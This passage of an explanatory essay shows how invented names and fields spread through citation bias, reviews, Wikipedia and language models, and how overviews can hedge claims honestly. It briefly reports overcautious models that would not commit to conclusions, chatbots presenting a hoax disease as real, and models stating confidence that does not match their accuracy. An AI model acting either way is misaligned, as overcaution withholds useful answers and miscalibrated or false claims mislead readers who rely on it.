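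2. He collected each statement about the claim and the references given for it, 675 citations in all. He marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and noted which papers reported relevant data of their own.
3. He turned the papers into a network, with citations as arrows between them. A program then ranked the papers' authority from the pattern of arrows alone, much as a search engine ranks web pages.

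The ten most authoritative papers all presented the claim as true. Only four had data on it, all four came from the same laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data.

Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Nobody had rebutted the six papers, but they received only 6% of the 214 citations to data on the claim, while the four supportive papers received the rest.

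Greenberg gave names to the distortions he found:

| Distortion | What authors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | Papers on animal and cell models made 31 of their 32 citations to the four supportive papers |
| Amplification | Support the claim by citing papers that have no data on it | Four reviews by one group lay on 95% of all citation paths |
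| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers wrote that a study had confirmed the claim, although it found no sign of the protein in three of five patients |
| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | "May represent early changes" became a flat statement that the protein appears before other damage |
| Dead end citation | Cite a paper that does not address the claim | This applied to 9 of 37 citations about when the protein appears |

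A citation path is a chain in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. Suppose two reviews cite one trial, and ten later papers each cite both reviews. That makes 20 paths from the later papers, all leading to the same trial. In the amyloid network, supportive citations increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths increased 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical side had 28 paths.

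One paper used a diverted citation to support a claim of consensus. It stated that researchers had "widely accepted" the protein's role in the disease and cited two earlier papers, one of which had suggested that the protein might have nothing to do with the death of muscle fibres.

To test how much citation bias mattered, Greenberg built a version of the network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical data available at the time. In that version, five of the six critical papers also ranked as authorities. He also obtained nine successful grant applications that mentioned the claim, and eight of them contained citation bias or one of the forms of invention.

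Greenberg didn't test whether the protein harms muscle, and he studied only one claim. Other researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere, though not always as strong. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network of 51 studies of surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. Those studies cited one another heavily, while a paper questioning whether the surgery works received two citations. In research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, papers that reported harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that didn't, according to *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol*.

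### Do review articles change the fields they describe?

In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) studied what happens to a body of research after someone reviews it, which is closer to grouping than the repeated claim about muscle that Greenberg studied. They used 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. The only articles they counted as reviews were those in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to survey a subject.

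They began with the individual papers that a review cites. They used a statistical model to estimate how many citations each paper would have received without being reviewed, given its age, its journal and how often authors cited it alongside reviewed work. For the typical reviewed paper, each review that cited it reduced its later citations by nearly 40%, usually because authors cited the review instead, although about 30% of reviewed papers gained citations.

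The researchers then linked any two of the papers that a third paper cited together, and compared the links in the seven years before a review with those in the seven years after it. Before a review, the papers tended to form several tight clusters with a few links between them. Afterwards the clusters loosened, and more of the links ran through a handful of central papers. These had often connected two clusters before the review, rather than being the leading work inside one.

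One example is a 1997 review of models that combine climate science with economics and politics. Before the review appeared, research on the atmosphere formed a distinct cluster. Afterwards, authors cited that research less often with other work on the atmosphere and more often with the combined models.

The reviewed subjects might have been coming together anyway, since editors are likely to commission a review when a subject is growing. To allow for this, McMahan and McFarland matched about 6,500 reviews with articles elsewhere, many of them also reviews, that cited similar sets of papers. The loosening of clusters shrank to about a third of the earlier estimate, a small effect at 7% of a standard deviation. The results hardly changed when they left out every later paper that cited the review. They take this as a sign that a review influences people who never cite it, but it could also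 mean that the matching missed something about how editors choose subjects.

McMahan writes in a summary for Social Science Space (2021) that "not every review author would center the same set of exemplary work." In McMahan's account, a review simplifies a new subfield according to its author's view, and the simplified version can then become established as a legitimate field. This is the best evidence that a reference synthesis can help create the grouping it describes.

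A chatbot's overview would not necessarily have the same effect. The study mostly compared Annual Reviews articles with other articles that summarised research, so it measured what an invited expert in a prestigious journal adds to an ordinary summary. McMahan and McFarland can't tell whether this effect comes from the journals' reputation or the authors', but a model-written page on an obscure website has neither kind of reputation.

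### When does naming help to make a real field?

Some fields began as an argument by a few people that a field ought to exist. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compare this process to a social movement. As Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes them, such a movement has "a more or less coherent program for scientific or intellectual change", which its core members consciously pursue through organised collective action. They propose four conditions that help:

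- High-status researchers are unhappy with the main tendencies of the day.
- The movement has access to resources such as jobs, funding and prestige.
- Its members have places, such as departments and laboratories, where they can meet possible recruits.
- They present their ideas in a way that fits the concerns of people already in the field.

Naming isn't on the list, but it fits under the last condition. According to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, this work of presentation includes making claims about the group's shared identity and telling a history of its origins and leading figures. Both are much easier with a name. A model also produces both when it writes the opening and the history section of an article on a field.

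A new field needs more than repetition to become accepted. Frickel's book is about genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals damage genes. Understanding Society's *The sociology of scientific discipline formation* (2019) quotes him describing the book as an account of "the scientists' social movement that created" the field. Genetic toxicology began with a handful of biologists who had little contact with one another and became an interdisciplinary science with its own societies, journals, conferences and courses. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel says he thinks ideas succeed when their supporters build networks and alliances, and he rejects the view that the best new ideas drive science by themselves.

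If the three groups in the checking-fatigue example read a model's overview, liked the name, began to cite one another and held a workshop every year, checking fatigue would be a field after a few years, and an encyclopedia could say so. The overview would still have been wrong when the model wrote it. If the groups never read it, publishing a thousand copies wouldn't create a field, although it might convince outsiders that one existed. Frickel and Gross's four conditions all concern what researchers do rather than how often a name appears in print, though Frickel and Gross offer them as a starting point drawn from case studies, not as a tested law.

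### How could the loop work with models?

The feared sequence has four steps:

1. A model writes an overview that presents "checking fatigue" as the name of an established field.
2. People or programs copy this into blog posts, study guides and other encyclopedias, often without saying where they found it.
3. A search system returns these pages when someone asks about the subject, or a developer includes them in the text used to train the next model.
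4. The next model writes an overview that cites several of the pages as independent evidence that the field exists.

This is amplification in Greenberg's sense, since the number of supporting pages grows while the evidence stays the same. It would also weaken the grouping test, because by the fourth step some published pages would describe the works as a field. A careful reader would have to check where each page's grouping came from and whether any page predates the first overview.

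There is good evidence that each step can happen. Meteorologists found invented terms in overviews written by current research tools, which is close to the first step. Chatbots already cite Grokipedia, though they aren't necessarily repeating an invented grouping when they do. Evidence of how the steps might connect has to come from cases in which someone traced a particular invention from its origin.

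### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to see what language models would do with it. She told a *Scientific American* podcast, quoted in *Smithsonian Magazine*, that she wanted a case that "leaves breadcrumbs throughout the whole system".

Two blog posts about the condition appeared on 15 March 2024. Two preprints (papers posted without peer review) followed on 26 April and 6 May, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026). The preprints' lead author didn't exist, and one included thanks to a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", a school from *Star Trek*.

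Chatbots were presenting the disease as real within weeks, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Mind Matters' *AI chatbots fronted a fake eye disease and told everyone about it*. Developers usually take longer than that to train and release a model, so the chatbots had probably found the pages by searching the web. The tests with invented names suggest that search tends to keep a model from accepting names that nobody has ever used. Here it probably had the opposite effect, even though there were only four pages to find.

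Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026) reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India also repeated the invention, citing the preprints as genuine in a paper for *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted the paper. A chatbot may have suggested the references, but the researchers could also have found the preprints themselves.

A real journal had published a paper that appeared to support the disease's existence, so a model could have cited that paper as further evidence. None of these reports describes a model citing it before the retraction. The case began as a hoax by people, so it is evidence about the second and third steps but not the first.

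### Vegetative electron microscopy

Scanning electron microscopy is a common laboratory technique. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is nonsense, but it appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar by April 2025. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two unrelated accidents. Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in the next. Decades later the phrase turned up in papers from Iran, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

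A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym spotted the phrase and commented on it online in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch (2025). Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for research fraud, then searched for it and found several more papers, most of which had authors from Iran.

Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original 1950s papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also supplied it. The researchers think the models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that many developers use for training.

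This is good evidence that a meaningless term can enter a model's training and stay there through several generations, but weaker evidence that models spread it. A model that completes a passage from an old paper may have memorised the passage, and might never use the phrase when asked about microscopes. The translation error could also account for many of the 22 papers, even if no model was involved. The phrase became more frequent in the 2020s, as one would expect if models were spreading it, but the timing alone doesn't show that they were.

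The publishers' response raises more concern about invented groupings. Some publishers retracted papers containing "vegetative electron microscopy", and others defended them. Elsevier tried to justify the term before issuing a correction. If people can find a meaning for that phrase, they will have much less trouble with "checking fatigue", whose meaning is already obvious.

Such a term is also hard to remove. Snoswell and colleagues point out that filtering out the phrase would delete articles that explain the mistake, including their own. The filter works only because the phrase has no legitimate use. If an invented grouping had an ordinary name, nobody could screen papers for it this way, because honest authors would use the same words.

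### What happens when Wikipedia is part of the loop?

An invented name can spread from Wikipedia to published sources and back without a language model. In July 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. British newspapers and a book from a university press later used the name, and Wikipedia's article came to cite one of the newspapers as its source, as Eric Randall recounted in *The New Yorker* in 2014. The cartoonist Randall Munroe had named this kind of circular sourcing "citogenesis" in 2011.

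The false statement became partly true, because some people now call the coati a Brazilian aardvark. Repetition can make a name real, since a name only needs people to use it, but it could not make bixonimania a real disease.

Models could speed up this circle if they write much of Wikipedia's text. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran detection programs on new articles from August 2024. The programs, set to flag only 1% of articles written before ChatGPT, flagged more than 5% of the new English articles and smaller shares of the German, French and Italian ones. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, measured changes in how often certain words appear and estimated that models had an influence of about 1% to 2% in some categories of article.

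One estimate measures the share of new articles that look machine-written, and the other measures a shift in vocabulary across mostly older articles. Both predate English Wikipedia's 2026 ban on model-written text, so neither shows the current level of such text. They also don't measure how many groupings came from models. A detector can't identify a heading that an editor took from a chatbot's outline, and a machine-written article about a village may contain no groupings.

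### Has any of this happened to a field or a school?

The traced cases all concern a smaller kind of invention:

| Case | What was invented | Who started it | Who repeated it | Did later writers cite the copies as support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amyloid in muscle | Nothing outright, but authors turned a hypothesis into fact | Researchers | Researchers | Yes |
| Bixonimania | A disease | Researchers, as a test | Chatbots and one group of authors | Not known |
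| Vegetative electron microscopy | A term | Scanning and translation errors | Authors and models | Not known |
| Brazilian aardvark | A name for an animal | A student, as a joke | Newspapers and a book | Yes |

No model in these cases coined the name of a field or school that people later accepted. That may mean it rarely happens, but it would also be hard to notice. Investigators could trace bixonimania and the microscopy phrase because the words were new or absurd, and they could show that what the words described didn't exist. To trace an invented field, they would have to find the earliest use of an ordinary-looking phrase, show that a model wrote it, and show that later authors got it from there instead of thinking of it themselves.

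The School of Names is the nearest human precedent. Later writers kept using the Han archivists' label for some two thousand years, and GPT-5-mini repeated it too. The label was not questioned until specialists went back to the surviving texts.

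## What would honest hedging look like?

The checking-fatigue overview could have kept its topic and all five papers and still been honest, but it made strong claims on evidence that supports only weak ones. Changing the claim to "checking fatigue may be an established field" would hardly help, because the five papers contain no evidence about whether such a field exists. Making a weaker claim and stating it plainly usually works better.

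### What evidence does each claim need?

The table lists the four claims from weakest to strongest. The checking-fatigue case has no workshop or survey to cite, so the last two rows show what a writer could say if there were one.

| Claim | Evidence to hold before writing | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| These works go together here | A reason that readers can check, such as a shared question | "This article brings together five papers on whether people check chatbot answers." |
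| The works have a name | Passages in which published authors use the name for these works | "Group 1 calls the decline 'checking fatigue'." |
| The works form a field | A review, journal or conference on the subject, or a study of who cites whom | "Researchers have held a yearly workshop on the subject since 2024." |
| Researchers agree | A survey, an official statement or a review that reports researchers' opinions | "In a 2026 survey of 300 researchers, 81% accepted the result." |

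The wording in each row describes the evidence instead of grading it. "Established" has no agreed threshold, so two careful people looking at the same evidence are much more likely to disagree about whether a field is established than about whether its workshop takes place.

In intermediate cases, the wording should match what the sources support. If two unconnected groups used the name, "some researchers call this checking fatigue" would be fair. If a review used it as the ordinary term, "known as checking fatigue" would also be fair. If a review called the work "an emerging field", a writer could attribute that description to the review. No standard sets these thresholds, and another writer might want three groups before writing "some researchers". To call researchers a school, the writer also needs a source that connects each member with the shared position.

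### The overview rewritten

Under the title "How people check chatbot answers", the overview might read:

> This article brings together five papers, by three research groups, on whether people check chatbots' answers. The grouping is the author's own. The three groups do not cite one another, and a search in November 2026 found no review, conference or journal that treats their work as one subject. Papers A, B and C found that people checked less over time, and paper D found no change. Papers A and B come from one group, which calls the decline "checking fatigue". Papers C and D come from a second group, which does not use the term. Paper E, from the third group, did not measure change over time.

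The sentence about the search is a narrower claim than "this is not a field". The writer looked in certain places on a certain date and found nothing, which is some evidence that no field exists but doesn't prove it. The same problem occurs in medical reviews. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) notes that authors often misuse the phrases "no evidence of effect" and "evidence of no effect", which mean different things.

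"Three of four" can look like a vote, so the rewritten version also identifies which papers share a group. If a language model chose the grouping, the article should disclose that instead of crediting an author.

This version is much longer than the original sentence. Where space is short, a writer could write, "Three of four studies, by two research groups, found that people check chatbot answers less over time, which one group calls 'checking fatigue'." That is about as long as the false original. It leaves out whether the work is a field, but few readers will miss that.

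### Why do group 1's two papers count as one use of the name?

Group 1 coined "checking fatigue" and used it in both of its papers. The second paper is no evidence that anyone else likes the term. A name becomes shared when people who didn't coin it choose to use it. If group 1 published 20 more papers on checking fatigue, a search would return 22 papers, but they would still count as one independent use.

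Independence means something different for results than for names. Papers A and B could count as two pieces of evidence for a decline if they rest on separate data, though any flaw in the group's method might affect both. They would still count as only one independent use of the name. If group 2 read paper A and adopted the term in its next paper, that would be a second, because group 2 made its own decision to adopt it.

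Quoting a name isn't the same as using it, since a paper that mentions "what group 1 calls 'checking fatigue'" may go on to reject the term. An overview that a model wrote isn't evidence of wider use either, because it may have started that use.

### How do climate scientists and medical reviewers grade claims?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, needs authors from many disciplines to express doubt in the same way. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask them to rate evidence and agreement separately. Evidence can be limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement can be low, medium or high. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results.

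Authors may then combine the two judgements into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two terms instead of a confidence level. When there is enough information to estimate probabilities, a further scale assigns words to them. "Likely" means 66–100%, and "very likely" means 90–100%. "About as likely as not" means 33–66%, and authors should not use it when they don't know.

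Rating evidence and agreement separately is useful because a subject can have plenty of one and little of the other. If one laboratory publishes twenty papers that report the same result from the same data, agreement is high but the evidence is limited. For the claim that people check chatbot answers less over time, a writer might choose "limited evidence, medium agreement".

In the panel's previous report, "agreement" meant "the level of concurrence in the literature on a particular finding", according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017). High agreement in that sense supports writing "the published studies agree", but under Wikipedia's rule for consensus claims, "researchers agree" would need a source that directly reports what scholars think.

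Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors for a "traceable account" of how they judged the evidence and agreement behind each main finding. When one finding depends on another, authors should evaluate the two separately. A consensus claim depends on there being a field, or some other definite group of experts, so a writer should first check that such a group exists.

Medicine has a different system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, describe its four levels of certainty. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find serious problems of five kinds:

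- imprecision, when the range of plausible effects is too wide
- inconsistency between studies
- risk of bias in how researchers ran the studies
- indirectness, for example when the patients studied differ from those the question is about
- publication bias, when some results are less likely to reach print

Each level has its own wording:

| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment improves the outcome. |
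| Moderate | The treatment likely improves the outcome. |
| Low | The treatment may improve the outcome. |
| Very low | We are very uncertain about whether the treatment has a benefit. |

A rating applies to one claim, and the same data can support a weak claim better than a strong one. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, there were 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with the drugs, and the 95% interval ran from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole interval is on the side of benefit, so imprecision is no reason to doubt that the drugs prevent some deaths. But if reviewers want to claim an *important* reduction, and define that as at least 10 fewer deaths per 1,000, they have to lower the rating because the interval includes smaller reductions. Similarly, the five checking-fatigue papers give some support to the claim that there is a decline, but none to the claim that there is a field.

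Reviewers can also work backwards from the wording to the rating. In another of Guyatt and colleagues' examples, patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, took a reduced dose of corticosteroids. There were 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. A reviewer who can't decide how far to lower the rating can ask whether "likely reduces deaths" or "may reduce deaths" gives the right impression. Here "may" is clearly right, so the rating drops two levels. A writer can similarly test "an established field" by comparing it with weaker wordings and asking which one the sources support.

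GRADE is simpler to read than the IPCC's system but loses some information. When a treatment gets a low rating, the wording is "may" whether there are few studies or the studies conflict. Santesso and colleagues tried different wording for each reason but dropped it after discussion.

The IPCC's scales keep that information, but even IPCC authors don't apply them uniformly. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts working on IPCC reports. The experts' confidence rose more with evidence than with agreement. When the evidence was robust but agreement was low, 14% wouldn't give a confidence level, compared with 3% when both were high. The probabilities they attached to terms such as "likely" only partly matched the IPCC's guidance. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, notes complaints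 that authors had applied the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear.

Neither system rates claims about whether a field exists. Both start after someone has decided which question the studies answer. Their practices, especially judging each claim separately and showing the reasons, are more useful here than their rating scales.

### Why don't general disclaimers help?

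Suppose an overview has 50 sentences, of which 5 are wrong, and a notice at the bottom warns that AI can make mistakes. The notice is true, but a reader who takes it seriously can only trust every sentence a little less, including the 45 that are right. In the original checking-fatigue overview, such a notice would cast the same doubt on the accurate descriptions of the papers as on the phrase "established field".

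In Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues describe a summary table with a row for each important outcome, up to seven. Each row gives the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence, so a reader can see, for example, that a drug's effect on pain is well supported but its effect on sleep is not.

Readers learn almost nothing from "some experts argue," even when it is attached to one claim. It could refer to two experts or two thousand, and they could have run trials or written opinion columns. One way to test a hedge is to ask whether different evidence would make it false. "Some experts argue that people check less over time" would remain true after almost any new study, but "three of four studies found a decline" would become false as soon as a fifth appeared, and the writer would have to correct it.

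### How do readers respond to uncertain wording?

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) summarises two experiments, by Kim and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025), in which people's reliance on AI depended on how confident its wording made it seem. Reliable expressions of uncertainty could improve people's accuracy, trust and satisfaction, but a hedge helps only if it appears more often on answers that are wrong. The title of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) suggests that people also rely too much on overconfident models in languages other than English.

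Citations and fluent prose can work against a hedge. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support, although access to sources could also help people spot wrong answers. Hadad and colleagues cite studies in which fluent model-written text made people more confident in its accuracy, even with no sign that anyone had checked it. The original checking-fatigue overview was fluent and had five real citations, so one cautious word might have had little effect.

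Some hedges also confuse people. Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people who write or use medical reviews and discussed wording with others at workshops. Of the 91 respondents who weren't part of the project, 52% rejected "likely" for low-certainty evidence, 50% rejected "appears" and 57% "suggests". Some people thought "appears" sounded supernatural, and others pointed out that "may" could mean "may or may not". The researchers had planned to revise any wording that more than 40% rejected, but they kept "suggests" as an option beside "may". Respondents also worried that people would misread "we are uncertain", and preferred to say that the *evidence* is uncertain.

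Most of these respondents were specialists in review methods, and they judged whether wording was acceptable without reporting what they understood by it. The IPCC survey did measure understanding, and its experts gave wider ranges for the same likelihood word when they read it in a sentence from a report than when they saw it alone. This is a reason to use counts and names where possible, since "one of three research groups" leaves less room for interpretation than "limited evidence".

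None of this research tested claims about fields. Researchers could easily do so by showing half the participants the original overview and half the rewritten one, then asking whether checking fatigue is a recognised field. Until someone does, it is only an assumption that readers notice "the grouping is the author's own".

### Does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

A writer could rely on a model's stated confidence that a field exists only if the model were well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it was right about 70% of the time when it stated 70% confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which models explained their reasoning and rated their confidence at 94% on average, whether their explanations were good or bad.

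Later findings are similar, at least for confidence expressed in words. According to the same paper, Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models hedge little because they favour helpful, decisive answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models' expressions of doubt didn't reliably track their underlying certainty, and a 2026 study in which those expressions could differ from what people expect. So a model can choose a hedge that doesn't match its certainty, and readers can misread that hedge.

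Eikema and colleagues (2025) developed Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a training method that made models' hedges match their certainty better. But a model's certainty is a poor guide to whether an obscure field exists, because models tend to treat rare real names much like invented ones, as PhantomBench showed. A model might express doubt about "checking fatigue" because the papers are obscure or because nobody treats them as a field, and the reader couldn't tell which. It is safer to ask the model for a source that describes the field and then read it.

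### Checks before publication

Someone who has drafted an overview can test a doubtful heading in five steps:

1. *Search for the name.* Try the exact phrase and some reworded versions, then read the passages, because a match alone means little. Check the dates too, because pages that appeared after the overview may have copied it.
2. *Count independent uses.* Sort the matches by research group and leave out those that only quote the name. For "checking fatigue", this leaves one.
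3. *Look for a source that states the consensus.* If there isn't one, delete the claim or report the individual findings.
4. *Search for dissent.* Include phrases such as "no change" and "failed to replicate", and look for authors who reject the category itself. Search by subject as well as by following citations, since authors may rarely cite critical papers, as in the amyloid case.
5. *Sort the works a second way.* See whether the same papers still end up together.

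The last check needs some explanation. The overview put all five papers under one heading because they share a topic. Other features divide them differently:

| Feature | Papers together |
|---|---|
| Research group | A and B; C and D; E |
| Whether the paper measured change | A, B, C and D; E |
| Result | A, B and C; D; E |

None of these ways of sorting the papers puts all five together, and each leaves paper E on its own. Only papers A and B are always grouped together, and only they use the name "checking fatigue". That heading therefore fits group 1's work well and the rest badly. A plain heading about checking chatbot answers fits all five, because it describes only their topic.

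It helps if a second person does the sorting before seeing the first person's headings. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view once someone has expressed it, and then become too confident in it. They suggest authors write down their own judgements before any discussion. Another chatbot is a weaker check, because the models in TaxoBench produced categories like one another's.

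This check shows how much a heading depends on one person's choice of features, and so how clearly the article should present it as a choice. A grouping can fail the check and still be useful, because competent people often sort the same papers differently. Passing doesn't mean that anyone else recognises the grouping.

If a model edits the text afterwards, the writer should check the hedges again, because models often change how certain a finding sounds when they paraphrase it.

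### Can software take headings from researchers' own words?

*InsightRAG* describes a system that does part of this checking automatically. Many research papers have a related-work section, in which the authors sort earlier papers and explain how they differ. The system uses these sections to build an overview in four steps:

1. It starts with one paper and follows citations backwards and forwards. It keeps a linked paper only if an author has written about the link and the paper fits the topic that the user defined.
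2. It collects the phrases that authors use to describe each cited paper, and merges phrases with similar meanings.
3. It counts how many citing papers connect each phrase with each paper. If two papers describe paper C as research on "reliance on chatbots" and one describes it as research on "checking fatigue", the counts are 2 and 1. It then looks for a set of categories with high counts, subtracting a penalty for each category so that the list doesn't grow too long.
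4. A language model revises the categories and writes each section from the papers assigned to it.

In tests on ten computer science topics, the system found an average of 41% of the papers in human-written surveys, while none of the other systems found more than 11%. Its citations also supported its claims much more often. In a blind comparison, five of six experts preferred its categories to a rival system's.

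The evidence on headings is weaker. On a scale where 1 is best, the system's categories scored 0.797 for matching what authors had written in related-work sections, compared with 0.782 for an ordinary language model. The system also depended on revision by a model, which raised the outline's average quality score from 0.48 to 3.60. Revision improved the match with authors' descriptions too, from 0.733 to 0.797, but a heading that a model has merged and revised may still be one that no author used.

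The counts in the third step can also mislead, because they include every citing paper. If group 1 published eight more papers that called paper A a study of checking fatigue, the count would rise by eight, although only one group used the name. The related-work sections have the same problem as any overview, because an author who puts five papers under one heading may have grouped them only to organize a paragraph.

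The checking-fatigue papers would be a good test. Starting from paper A, the system would probably find paper B and then stop, since the three groups don't cite one another. A person might take this as a sign that no field exists. The system would presumably write a survey of the two papers, because that is its task. All ten test topics came from existing surveys, so the researchers didn't test what happens when a subject isn't recognised.

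Even so, the method gives more evidence for a heading than asking a model to invent one. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model does invent the headings, to help reviewers judge whether a paper's ideas are new. The system has produced public reports on more than 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. For each submission, the model sorts up to 50 related papers into categories in a single step, using their titles and abstracts. A program then checks that every paper appears exactly once and that the model hasn't invented any, but it doesn't check the category names. The top category stands for "the overall research field", so every submission gets a field even if none exists.

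OpenNovelty has two features worth borrowing. The model writes a short rule for what belongs in each category and another for what doesn't, so a reader can see why a paper was put there. The system also rewords each search query twice using other academic terms, which may help it find work that goes by a different name.

### Should reference works be free to propose new groupings?

A good grouping may be the most valuable part of an overview. Someone who notices that three unconnected research groups study the same question has found something none of the groups seems to know, and readers miss it if the encyclopedia can't print it. McMahan and McFarland's study suggests that reviews can help connect scattered work. An encyclopedia that only repeats published categories will also repeat old mistakes. Chris Fraser's criticism of the label "School of Names" appears in the *Stanford Encyclopedia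 of Philosophy*, a reference work. A Wikipedia editor who reached the same view first would have had to wait for someone to publish it.

This is a strong argument against applying Wikipedia's ban everywhere. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and readers often can't judge an editor's expertise, so editors reasonably rely on published judgements. A specialist who signs an article can offer their own judgement, and readers know whose it is.

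But the argument doesn't justify the original checking-fatigue overview, which presented its grouping as a field that already existed. A reference work can publish the same grouping if it explains the grouping and labels it as the author's, as d'Alembert did with his division of knowledge and as medical reviewers are supposed to do under the SWiM checklist. The label takes a few words, and the connection between the papers is just as interesting when readers know who made it.

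Someone who copies the article may leave out the label, and the next reader will then see an ordinary heading. A descriptive heading such as "Five studies of how people check chatbot answers" is therefore safer than "The checking-fatigue literature" with a note underneath. Labeling a grouping also doesn't make it a good one. A specialist's reputation gives readers some reason to take a new grouping seriously, but a model's overview has no such backing. It should at least state which papers the model considered and why it grouped them. It should also avoid coining names, because a plain description can make the same connection without looking like an established term.

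### What does too much hedging cost?

Hedges can mislead readers as well as protect them. "Some researchers believe that smoking causes lung cancer" is literally true, but it suggests that researchers disagree when the evidence is overwhelming. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors that they may state findings with overwhelming evidence as facts, without qualifiers. They also say that authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they included them. In an encyclopedia, it is often better to leave out a claim that needs that much caution.

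A sentence with several hedges is hard to follow. In the survey by Santesso and colleagues, 45% to 50% of respondents rejected two statements that described an effect as small, possible and unimportant, and some said that so many qualifiers could be confusing. The researchers also warn that applying their wording automatically could produce a list of monotonous statements. If "may" appears in every sentence of an article, it doesn't help readers tell strong claims from weak ones.

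A writer can also escape criticism by saying almost nothing. "Researchers have studied how people use technology" needs no hedge, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether people check chatbot answers. IPCC authors should write findings that are general enough to reflect the evidence "but not so general that they lose substantive meaning".

Simply telling a model to be more cautious may therefore replace overconfidence with excessive caution. Some models are already too cautious, as GPT-5.4 was in Belem and colleagues' newspaper task and as others were when they wouldn't commit to a conclusion about conflicting medical studies.

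An article should say "The grouping is the author's own" only where someone has looked for a published source for the grouping and not found one. If a model added the sentence to every article, it would be as useless as a notice that AI can make mistakes. It would also be false in some of them, such as an article on organic chemistry, which has journals, university departments and textbooks.
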